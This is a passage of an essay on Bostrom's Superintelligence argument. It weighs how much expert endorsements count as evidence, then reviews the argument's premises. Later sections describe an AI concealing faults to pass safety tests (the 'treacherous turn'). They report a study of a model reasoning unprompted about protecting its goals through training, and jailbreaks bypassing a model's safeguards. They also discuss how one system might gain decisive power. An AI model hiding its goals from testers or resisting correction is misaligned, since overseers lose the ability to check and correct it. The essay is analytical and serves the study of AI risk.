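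The signatories endorsed a policy, which is neither H nor S. The statement's introduction mentions worries ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to human extinction, and a person could sign because of any of them. Someone sure of H might refuse to sign because he thinks nobody could enforce a ban. Still, signing this statement is better evidence that someone accepts H than signing the open letter of January 2015, which only asked for research, because few people would ban a technology they thought was safe.

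Hinton and Bengio had been warning about AI for more than two years, so anyone who had already counted their opinions learned almost nothing from their signatures. It was much harder to predict that Bannon and Prince Harry would sign the same document, but that was because of their politics. Neither man had any obvious way of noticing a flaw in the source argument that Bostrom's other readers had missed. Like the student who rolls a die before he copies, they were unpredictable for reasons unrelated to whether the answer was right. As usual, the list also leaves out people who read the petition and declined to sign.

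The second list, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before shares in Anthropic began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised it. Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the center also accused Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause and lobbying to weaken safety bills.

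The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that the signers "disagree on almost everything", and the list of names supports his claim. Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Torres and Pinker both signed too.

Agreement of this kind can be stronger evidence than agreement among allies. Suppose a safety researcher has signed a statement that Anthropic is unsafe, and you now think the charge is 50 per cent likely to be true. A close colleague who shares his assumptions, and would make the same mistakes, would sign 90 per cent of the time if the charge were true and 80 per cent if it were false. The colleague's signature has a likelihood ratio of 1.125, so it raises your estimate to 53 per cent. An accelerationist would sign only 30 per cent of the time if the charge were true,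 but 10 per cent if it were false. Although he is much less likely to sign, his signature has a likelihood ratio of 3 and would raise your estimate from 50 to 75 per cent.

That advantage mostly disappears if each camp has its own grudge against Anthropic. An accelerationist may resent its lobbying for regulation, and Igor Babuschkin, another signer, co-founded its competitor xAI. The text combines complaints about safety, marketing and lobbying, so people could sign it for different reasons. If the accelerationist had a 25 per cent chance of signing even if Anthropic were safe, his ratio falls to 1.2, little better than the colleague's.

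The number of signatures adds less evidence than the variety of the first signers. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 signatures by the evening of 19 November. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, reported more than 1,000 by 24 November. So more than half of the signers joined after the famous names were public, and some of them may have signed only because people they admired had.

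The signatures are very weak evidence for H, however much they count against Anthropic. The text presents the danger of AI escaping human control as something Anthropic warns about, so a person could sign because they believe the warning and think the company is reckless, or because they think the warning is nonsense and the company is hypocritical. The headline of Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published the same day, emphasises the race, and a reader could easily conclude from it that every signer fears self-improving AI.

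Pinker does not share the fear of extinction. Five days after the statement came out, Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguished AI safety from AI doom and again rejected the latter. He repeated his case on 27 November on a podcast, Shermer's *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026). Soares and Pinker signed the same three sentences about Anthropic, but at least one of the two men is wrong about H.

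## What an endorsement is worth after you have read the argument

Anyone with a few free evenings can read *Superintelligence* and judge the original argument directly. Someone who has done so may learn nothing more from Gates's recommendation of the book.

### How an argument can replace its endorser

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener at first gives the geologist's claim a 90 per cent chance of being true and the delinquent's 10 per cent. Once both have presented equally good, full technical cases and the listener has confirmed their references, the geologist has at best a minor advantage.

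Learning who made an argument adds little once you fully know the argument, but you still need to hear the argument if you know only who is speaking. Suppose one person explains a claim about physics well and another defends a different claim with several unsupported steps. A listener should still prefer the first claim after learning that both speakers are physicists, or that both are clowns.

Yudkowsky explains the difference with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10 per cent of the night. While it runs, the pavement is slippery 90 per cent of the time. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9 per cent. Once you know that the sprinkler is on, learning that it is also night doesn't change the 90 per cent chance, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. One piece of evidence *screens off* another if the second no longer changes the probability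 of the hypothesis once you have the first.

Arguments and experts form a similar chain:

truth → argument → expert belief

True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts who meet those arguments tend to believe the claims. When you learn that an expert believes something, you reason backwards to the existence of a good argument, and from there to the truth. If you already have the argument, the first step tells you nothing new:

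P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that H starts at even odds. The argument for H is strong 80 per cent of the time if H is true and 20 per cent of the time if H is false. An expert believes H 90 per cent of the time if the argument is strong and 30 per cent of the time if it is weak, and nothing else influences him. His belief alone has a likelihood ratio of 0.78 ÷ 0.42, or about 1.86, which raises the probability of H to 65 per cent. If you then examine the argument yourself, the probability becomes 80 per cent if you find it strong and 20 per cent if you find it weak. In both cases the expert's belief no longer changes the probability, because for an argument of a given strength he is equally likely to believe H whether H is true or false.

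### What the equation leaves out

The equation holds only under two conditions. The reader must be able to follow every step of the argument, since otherwise, as Yudkowsky says, technical arguments are "just impressive noises". The endorser must also have stated everything he relied on, including any authorities he listened to. Hawking came closest to meeting the second, because he set out his reasoning on Reddit and credited Omohundro. Musk did not meet it if he learned something at DeepMind that Bostrom's readers could not know.

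Yudkowsky concedes that everyone must rely on authority to some extent. A good authority is more likely to know of any evidence against a claim, and you cannot make up for that by studying the evidence he did consider. Judging a step in an argument may also require intuitions that take thirty years of experience to develop. Yudkowsky would therefore give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from E. T. Jaynes, a leading theorist of the subject, than to the same statement from himself. But a better argument easily outweighs this small advantage. Yudkowsky once used algebra to find a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

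The first of these concessions adds more weight to Stuart Russell's endorsement than to those of Hawking, Musk or Gates. An AI researcher of Russell's standing would probably have known of any technical results that counted against Bostrom's argument, while the other three could easily have missed them.

In a comment under the essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the conditions almost never hold. He wrote that only a few technical fields have audiences who can follow a full case, and that even there people seldom present one. The arguments they state are often "only a small fraction of what convinced someone to support a position". Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that people usually defer too much when they could judge part of an argument for themselves. He also made an exception for global warming, where so many observations matter that someone checking them alone would do worse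 than someone trying to pick the right authority.

Hanson's objection shows that an endorsement can keep some value after you have read the argument. How much depends on what the unstated part was. Suppose the expert in the example also has private evidence, so that when the argument is strong he believes H 95 per cent of the time if H is true and 80 per cent of the time if H is false. His belief then raises the probability of H from 80 to about 83 per cent. If the unstated part was instead a frightening film or admiration for a friend, it would have moved him just as much if H were false, so the probability stays at 80 per cent.

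### Judging the argument and judging the arguer

Many people who read a persuasive book judge its author instead of its argument. Goldman distinguishes two kinds of justification a reader can have for a conclusion. A reader has *direct* justification if he has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. He has *indirect* justification if he infers from the way someone argues that this person probably knows the subject, and therefore that the conclusion is probably right.

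Direct justification is hard for a novice because much of an expert's case consists of statements an outsider cannot check. Goldman calls these statements *esoteric*, and those an outsider can check *exoteric*. Indirect justification is easier. Suppose one expert in a debate answers every piece of evidence her opponent produces, while he never manages to answer hers. A novice who cannot tell whether any of her answers are correct still has some reason to think that she knows more.

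Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are tricky evidence. They may show that a speaker has thought about the objections before, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses reply just as smoothly. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who points out that an expert's manner is least trustworthy where people pay well for experts who seem convincing.

A book gives weaker indirect evidence than a debate, because the author chooses which objections to answer. Someone who finishes *Superintelligence* thinking "he has an answer for everything" has learned something about Bostrom's thoroughness but very little about the objections he left out. That reader has not met Yudkowsky's first condition, so other people's opinions of the argument can still be evidence for them.

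### When you might have misread the argument

A reader who follows every step of an argument can still be wrong about whether the steps hold. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), Thomas Kelly describes a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture, recognises that her proof is sound, and is practically certain of the result. She then shows the proof to her colleagues one at a time, taking care that they do not influence each other, and every one of them calls it unsound. Kelly thinks she should become less confident, even though her proof is sound.

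The colleagues have given her *higher-order evidence* rather than new facts about numbers. Higher-order evidence is evidence about her other evidence, such as how strong it is or how well she can assess it. Kelly compares it to knowing that you are tired, which is a reason to trust a calculation you did late at night less than one you did in the morning, even if the steps were the same. In an earlier paper he doubted that other people's opinions could matter to someone who already had all their evidence, partly because that seemed to count the evidence twice, but he later changed his mind.

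Yudkowsky's equation assumes that the reader knows how good the argument is, but he knows only how good it seems to him. If his impression could be wrong, another reader's verdict is still informative. The four invented readers in the table each give S a 30 per cent chance before opening the book, and all find it convincing. They then learn that a weak checker, with the same 50 and 40 per cent rates as before, has endorsed it too.

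| Reader | Convinced by a working argument | Convinced by a broken argument | P(S) after reading | P(S) after the endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell them apart | 90% | 90% | 30% | 35% |
| Fair judge | 80% | 40% | 46% | 52% |
| Strong judge | 90% | 5% | 89% | 91% |
| Perfect judge | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

After reading the argument, only the perfect judge gets no further evidence from the endorsement. For the other three judges, the endorsement multiplies the odds of S by 1.25, as it did before they read the book, although this raises the strong judge's probability of S by only 2 percentage points.

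These figures assume that you and the endorser make mistakes independently, which probably overstates the value of his endorsement. A flaw you missed is probably harder to see than average, so he is more likely to have missed it too. If he would endorse 48 per cent of the broken arguments that fool you, instead of 40, his ratio falls to 0.5 ÷ 0.48, or 1.04.

### How far to trust your own verdict

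Philosophers disagree about how much weight a reader should give his own assessment when someone equally capable reaches a different one. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) argues that he should give it no more weight than the other person's. He should set aside his reasoning about the disputed question, estimate how likely he was to be right if the two of them disagreed, and use that estimate as his confidence that he is right. If he thought they were equally reliable, his confidence should be 50 per cent.

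Elga supports this with an example of two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. If one of them could be 70 per cent confident of being right each time they disagreed, he would eventually be almost certain that he was the better judge without checking any results, which Elga finds absurd.

Kelly replies that this view stops the original evidence from counting. Suppose two people study evidence that supports a claim to only 30 per cent. Both misread it, so one gives the claim 70 per cent and the other 90. They compare figures and settle on 80. Kelly argues that Elga's view now makes 80 per cent reasonable for both of them, although neither had a good reason for anything near it.

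Kelly prefers the Total Evidence View, his name for the position that the argument and other people's verdicts on it both count as evidence. Either can overwhelm the other. If friends split a restaurant bill and one of them calculates a share larger than the whole bill, the others can ignore him, however good he usually is at arithmetic. But if very many capable people independently reach the same verdict, their agreement can outweigh anything one reader sees in the argument.

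The second case requires independence, which Kelly thinks real experts often lack. He cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that most philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between truths that depend only on meaning and truths that depend on the world. Most of those trained at Harvard, where the leading philosopher rejected the distinction, rejected it too. Kelly concludes that anyone who assumes such people reached their views independently will overrate their opinions and underrate the arguments.

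Weatherson (2009) trusts the argument even more. In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, he asks what happens to your evidence once you have formed a judgement from it. One answer is that the judgement screens off the evidence, much as knowing that a suspect was at the crime scene makes her fingerprints there redundant. Weatherson thinks Elga's view needs this answer. If that answer is wrong, the opposing judgements of two equals may cancel out, but the evidence can still break the tie.

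Weatherson gives several reasons to think that a judgement doesn't replace the evidence behind it. If it did, a judgement about that judgement would replace it in turn, and you would soon have no evidence left. He also describes Helen, a doctor twelve hours into a shift, by which point doctors in her world tend to be too cautious. She thinks a drug will probably help her patient but wants tests first, because it might do harm. If her judgement were all she had to go on, she should correct for being too cautious and prescribe the drug at once. Weatherson calls that a horrible breach of good practice, because she still has the medical evidence that the drug might do harm.

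Weatherson concludes that a person who has judged the evidence correctly should stick to her judgement, even if she has reason to think she is bad at judging. He later defended a similar position in his book *Normative Externalism*, and a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews called it extreme. The position is easiest to accept in simple cases. If you can see two apples and two oranges in a basket, a friend who counts five pieces of fruit should not make you doubt that there are four. But a reader who has misjudged a long argument about future machines usually feels just as sure as one who has judged it correctly, so Weatherson's rule doesn't help either of them find out whether he is right. Kelly's position is more useful to both, because it lets them recheck the argument when someone disagrees without treating the disagreement as decisive.

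### Why being convinced can prove so little

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in 2013, Scott Alexander describes having been like the reader in the first row of the table, who finds nearly everything convincing. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's radically different history of the ancient world and thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and could not believe he had been so foolish. The rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him too, and this went on for several more rounds.

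Alexander escaped by reading other cranks. Several were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. He decided that he was gullible about ancient history and would accept what professors of archaeology said. He reasoned that if false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true (a likelihood ratio of 1), and he should keep the opinion he started with.

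Alexander limits this policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He also admits that only people who never adopt it can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. In 2007, a policy of ignoring strange arguments would have led people to dismiss AI risk without considering it. Deferring to specialists is also harder on AI risk than in archaeology, because many AI researchers have never studied the underlying argument.

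Alexander writes that nobody he knows can refute Bostrom's argument about whether we live in a computer simulation, yet none of them live by it. So a reader who cannot fault *Superintelligence* may have learned more about Bostrom's skill at arguing than about whether S is true.

His endorsers may have had the same trouble. While discussing why so many terrorists are engineers, Alexander speculates that a very clever engineer may never have been "burned by arguments above his skill level" and so has not learned to distrust them. He is guessing about engineers in general, but his guess is a reason not to assume that Musk's or Gates's intelligence protected them.

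Alexander's experience suggests a test, which is to read Bostrom and then his best critic. If each convinces you completely until you read the other, your own reaction is very weak evidence, and you still need other people's opinions as much as you did before reading either.

### Advice for three readers

For someone who has not read the source argument, the three endorsements together are worth roughly as much as one from a weak checker. That is enough reason to open the book, but not to hold a firm opinion about H. Someone without time to read it will learn more from one person who has examined the argument closely and can say where it might fail than from a longer list of famous names.

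Someone who has read the argument but cannot judge its technical steps can still check whether an objection addresses what Bostrom wrote. Searle's point about malice, for example, does not. For the technical steps, he needs people with the relevant skill, and he should ask which steps their approval covers. Gates's praise for the whole book is weak evidence that its philosophy is sound. Goldman suggests looking at a person's credentials and at how other experts rate him, but points out that these largely show that he agrees with the experts who gave them. So a reader who has already counted a field's consensus as evidence should not count its members' qualifications as a separate reason to believe it.

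A reader who can judge every step of the argument should rely mainly on his own reading. He should still take account of any private evidence an endorser had, and use other readers to check for his own mistakes. If he finds the argument sound, a capable person who rejected it is more useful to him than another supporter, because the dissenter may have noticed something he missed.

A reader who finds a flaw in the argument should recheck it and then ask whether any of the endorsers considered it. If he is the strong judge in the table and the argument fails to convince him, the probability of S falls to about 4 per cent, and endorsements from three independent weak checkers would raise it only to 8 per cent. He would have more reason to doubt himself if several competent people had independently examined the same point and explained why it was not a flaw. There is no public record of Hawking,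 Musk or Gates doing that for any objection to the book.

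## Judging the argument itself, step by step

A reader looking for a flaw in the source argument first has to know what its steps are, and Bostrom never set them out as a list. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that he hedged most of his claims and offered only the "outlines of an argument" for fearing catastrophe. Critics have therefore rebuilt it in different ways. A version with six premises covers most of what they dispute:

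1. Machines can become far more capable than people in almost every area.
2. The change from roughly human ability to something far beyond it could be fast.
3. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
4. Most final goals give a machine reason to protect itself and gather resources.
5. Safe goals are hard to specify, and a dangerous machine may behave well in tests.
6. A leading system could gain enough power to impose its goals on everyone else.

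S, the proposition that the source argument works, is true only if all six premises hold and together support H.

### Can machines far exceed human ability?

Engineers can copy a program, edit it and give it more memory or faster processors, none of which they can do to a brain. Bostrom thinks these advantages are enormous. Brundage describes a comparison Bostrom borrows from Yudkowsky, in which the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. If human ability covers such a narrow range, there is no particular reason to expect AI progress to stop within it.

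The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio doubted this in 2015. He observed that whales and elephants have bigger brains than humans without being superintelligent, and he suspected that problems might grow so complex that machines would run into the same limits as people. In that case, computers might end up about as clever as people, with quicker access to knowledge.

Bengio has since become one of the most prominent people warning about AI, and no such wall has appeared at the human level. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted defenders using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. No system yet greatly exceeds people in virtually all areas, which is how Bostrom defines superintelligence. But the premise is only that machines can reach that level, and it is much harder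 to doubt than in 2014.

### How fast could the change be?

Bostrom's answer to this question depends on a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the amount of design effort going into the system, adjusted for quality. *Recalcitrance* is the amount of that effort needed for one unit of improvement. If a laboratory doubles its effort, progress doubles if the remaining problems are as hard as before, but stays the same if they have become twice as hard.

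At first, people do all the research. Once a machine can do AI research, its effort grows with its intelligence, and whether progress speeds up depends on recalcitrance, the difficulty of raising intelligence further. The table assumes that machines do all the research, that their effort is proportional to their intelligence, and that the first doubling of intelligence takes a year.

| What happens to recalcitrance each time intelligence doubles | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
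|---|---|---|
| It halves | 6 months | 2 years |
| It stays the same | 12 months | 10 years |
| It rises by 10 per cent | 13 months | 16 years |
| It doubles | 24 months | 1,023 years |

Bostrom's explosive model resembles the first row. Thorstad (2024) reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Bostrom supported the model with the history of computing, arguing that if computers doubled in capacity every 18 months while the effort of improving them stayed constant, each doubling must have made further progress twice as easy.

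Thorstad replies that the effort did not stay constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep hardware improving at the same pace grew eighteenfold. He also denies that capacity measures intelligence. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

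He also has more general reasons for doubt. Researchers usually find the easy ideas first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. A single bottleneck can also hold back a whole process. If engineers make nine-tenths of a computation instantaneous and cannot speed up the rest, the whole runs only ten times faster. And rapid growth often levels off. In 1960 a well-known model extrapolated the growth of the time and predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026.

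Defenders of the singularity hypothesis have mostly responded by making weaker claims. *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author, separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one and argues that the weak one is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to support. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but says it is credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

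The argument depends partly on whether many copies of an AI researcher would do proportionately more work than one. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, Davidson's co-author imagined duplicating a talented engineer called Ava. He expected the Avas' output to grow roughly in proportion to their number, whereas a company that kept hiring people would have to accept weaker candidates. A critic replied that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all of Ava's blind spots and no one to challenge them. Those shared blind spots could make the optimisation power of a million copies much smaller than it looks. The same problem arises when counting endorsers who all miss the same flaws.

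The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

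METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers.

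So AI now contributes noticeably to the top of Bostrom's fraction, which was speculation in 2014. One doubling of pace doesn't show what is happening to the bottom. Thorstad questions whether growth can continue through many doublings, and a year without bottlenecks is weak evidence that it can. A leap to superintelligence within hours or days, which Bostrom took seriously, still looks very unlikely, because building hardware and training large models take time. A change over a few years looks much more plausible than it did when Thorstad wrote.

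### Would a superintelligent machine choose better goals?

According to the orthogonality thesis, we can't count on a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out for itself that it ought not to harm people. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that Bostrom can make the thesis true only by changing what "intelligence" means halfway through the argument.

Müller and Cannon say that a machine would need *general* intelligence, the human kind but more of it, to escape human control. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out his orders, and general intelligence to a general, who can see that a battle is not worth winning. People can step back from their goals in the same way and sometimes change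 them, so Müller and Cannon ask why a machine with far more general intelligence could not.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary successor to AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. On Bostrom's account, it could think "I cannot win if I am turned off" and even "I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent", but apparently it could never think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call the line between these thoughts arbitrary.

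Haggstrom (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, concluded that Bostrom's argument survives. A defender need not claim that the machine is unable to reflect on its goals. A con man knows that fraud hurts people, and uses his understanding of them to choose his victims. A machine could likewise understand every human moral argument and give it no weight. If it considered changing its goal, it would have to judge the change by some standard, and the standard it already has is its goal.

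Müller and Cannon call this moral insight without moral motivation, and reply that its defenders still have to show that it is possible. That is fair, since some philosophers, following Kant, think that anyone who really knows what is right has some motive to do it. But nobody has shown that every possible mind must work that way, and relying on it would be very risky. Müller and Cannon admit that they could be wrong, and they think that even if they are right, highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

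A better objection is that the thesis, even if true, shows only that intelligent machines *could* have terrible goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers establish this and then proceed as if the machines probably would. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute, made a similar complaint in a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Engineers develop what a system can do and what it tries to do together, correcting both along the way, rather than drawing a goal at random from all the possible ones. For example, nobody will buy a cleaning robot that smashes vases, so its makers have to deal with its goals before they can sell it.

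The orthogonality thesis is therefore probably true, but it proves less than its role in the argument suggests. It means we can't count on intelligent machines having good goals just because they are intelligent, which is not enough to expect disaster. Whether real machines will have dangerous goals depends mainly on how people build them.

### Would most goals make survival and resources useful?

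Gallow grants Bostrom the assumption that Garfinkel rejects. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out what she would probably do.

He first points out that resources could be useful for Sia to *have* without being worth her while to *pursue*. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but most people don't try to become one because the effort and the risk of failure outweigh the likely benefit. A forecast of Sia's behaviour depends on whether resources are worth pursuing. If her only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to build advanced technology would just make you wait longer.

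Gallow proves that, for any two options in a one-off decision, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. When there are more options or a series of choices, he finds three biases:

- **Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance.** The value of a gamble averages over many outcomes, so it is seldom the best or the worst option. A predictable act is more often one or the other. In one of Gallow's examples with three acts, the chances that she chooses each are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.
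- **She leans towards acts that give her more choices later.** Suppose five prizes come up one at a time, and she can take each one or wait for the next. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she will want to take the first only one time in five.
- **She leans towards keeping her desires.** Suppose she can keep them and then choose between A and B, or change them and certainly end up with A. If each of the three possible outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three.

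Only the third bias is on Bostrom's list. Gallow shows that wanting more choices can conflict with wanting to survive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she lives. Most of the possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so she is more likely to pull it if her desires are random. Gallow concludes that the three biases support Bostrom's conclusion only weakly.

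Other philosophers doubt even goal preservation. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. It requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, so an agent that gives up a goal does not break that rule by no longer pursuing it. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the leading accounts do not support the dangerous conclusion.

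These criticisms weaken the claim about all possible goals more than the claim about the goals people will actually give machines. Companies want AI agents that can carry out long, open-ended projects, such as running a business. An agent that loses money, computing power or the ability to operate will usually fail at such projects. Stuart Russell's example, which Müller and Cannon quote, is a robot that "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". Even Gallow's milk-fetcher has some reason to avoid being switched off on the way to the shop, though almost none to take over the world. These reasons get stronger as tasks become longer and more open-ended.

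Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on what AI systems will want, and some has since appeared. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe their work at Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. They found that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, occasionally reasoned, without being prompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. In some cases it considered that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later.

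This looks like an early form of goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow accepts. It is not evidence that AI systems will seek resources, and GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman suspect that the behaviour grew out of habits the model acquired in training, when it learned to think about how its work would earn rewards. If so, it came from a particular training method, not from a law that governs all rational agents, and developers could perhaps train it away if they noticed it.

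### Can designers specify safe goals and check them?

In 2014 Bostrom worried about machines that take instructions literally. Brundage compares such a machine to a genie that does what people asked for, not what they wish they had asked for. Bostrom examined many apparent solutions, including an "oracle" that only answers questions, and found most of the intuitively appealing ones surprisingly dangerous.

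Language models have made this part of the problem look easier. A modern chatbot can correctly interpret a request to keep people safe and happy, and recognize that it doesn't mean putting them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. But a system can understand what people want without being motivated to provide it, as a con man does with his victims. The harder task now is to make a system adopt the intended goal, and then find out whether it has.

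Developers might get better at this. Muehlhauser, who shared Bostrom's concern, conceded in his World Economic Forum article that the technical problems might look less daunting after a few more decades of research. He also thought governments might cooperate as they did in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Garfinkel's point about gradual development is another reason for optimism, because many faults should show up while systems are still too weak to do much harm.

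Bostrom's treacherous turn is a reply to that hope, since a machine that expects people to correct its faults has a reason to hide them. This makes passing a safety test weaker evidence that a system is safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that you think a system is 80 per cent likely to be safe, and that safe systems pass the test 99 per cent of the time. If unsafe systems pass 20 per cent of the time, a pass raises your confidence to 95 per cent. If unsafe systems know what the testers want and pass 95 per cent of the time, safe and unsafe systems get nearly the same results, and a pass raises your confidence only to 81 per cent.

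To protect bad goals from training, a model would have to reason about how training works. Højmark and Newman found that GLM-5.3 can do this without prompting, though they did not find it using the ability to protect bad goals. They found the reasoning because the model wrote it out, so for now developers can examine a model's written reasoning as well as its behavior. Højmark and Newman recommend searching for such reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model.

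Evaluators do not think that current systems are the machines Bostrom feared. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, though METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Since 2014, it has become less plausible that a machine would take its instructions too literally, and more plausible that it would know what its examiners want to see. The premise that safe goals are hard to specify and check has therefore changed, but it is not clearly weaker.

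### Could one system gain decisive power?

Bostrom thought that a single project might get far enough ahead to achieve its aims worldwide, a position he called a *decisive strategic advantage*. Its superintelligence could then form a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-maker at the top.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2014 that intelligence is just a name for being good at many mental tasks. He argued that nobody can improve all of them in one place, so one project could not improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. Recent events support him so far. Fasano and colleagues report that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 had similarly strong capabilities about five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. They work for Anthropic, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate how quickly a rival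 caught up.

The value of a five-month lead depends on how fast intelligence is growing. In the table on recalcitrance, if each doubling takes a year, the leader is always about a third more intelligent than its pursuer. If recalcitrance halves with each doubling, the leader reaches a thousand times its starting level before the pursuer reaches five times its own. A short lead could therefore be decisive in Bostrom's explosive scenario but fairly unimportant in a slower one. The slower scenario currently looks more likely, so the singleton is the premise that has weakened the most.

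Thorstad thinks that writers who give up the intelligence explosion have more to prove, because slower growth gives rivals time to compete and everyone time to react. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replaced Bostrom's near-magical "superpowers" with more ordinary ones, such as hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons. Thorstad replies that nobody has shown in enough detail how these would add up to the end of humanity, when even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of it. This reply is strong against claims about extinction but weaker against H, which requires a catastrophe that people could not control, even if it doesn't kill everyone.

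Competition also brings its own dangers. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. A criminal who does this is misusing a model that follows instructions, so the result is not evidence for H. But it does show that one company's safety measures don't protect people from another company's models.

### Language models and Bostrom's later views

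The machine in Bostrom's explosive scenario improves its own design and pursues a final goal its programmers gave it. Language models, by contrast, first learned to predict human writing and were then trained in how to behave, so they absorbed a great deal about human values before they could do anything dangerous. Nobody wrote down a final goal for them, and it is unclear whether they have one. When they help improve AI, they do so inside companies that also need chips, electricity and human decisions.

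Most of these differences are reassuring, but not all. A programmer can read a goal that someone typed into a machine, but a language model's aims, if it has any, come from training, and researchers have to infer them from its behaviour and the reasoning it writes out.

Bostrom has changed his emphasis more than his argument. In his book *Deep Utopia* (2024), he asks how people would find purpose if AI went well and solved their practical problems. In a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because people now alive will die of ageing and disease without much better medicine. He is now far more willing to go ahead than most readers of *Superintelligence* would have guessed, but the comparison implies that he still thinks superintelligence could kill people.

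Bostrom was also less certain in 2014 than his reputation suggests. He wrote in his preface that he expected to have made many mistakes, and he thought outcomes ranging from extremely good to human extinction all had a significant chance. A reader who rejects the confident version of his conclusion may be rejecting something his admirers believe more firmly than he does.

### How the premises combine

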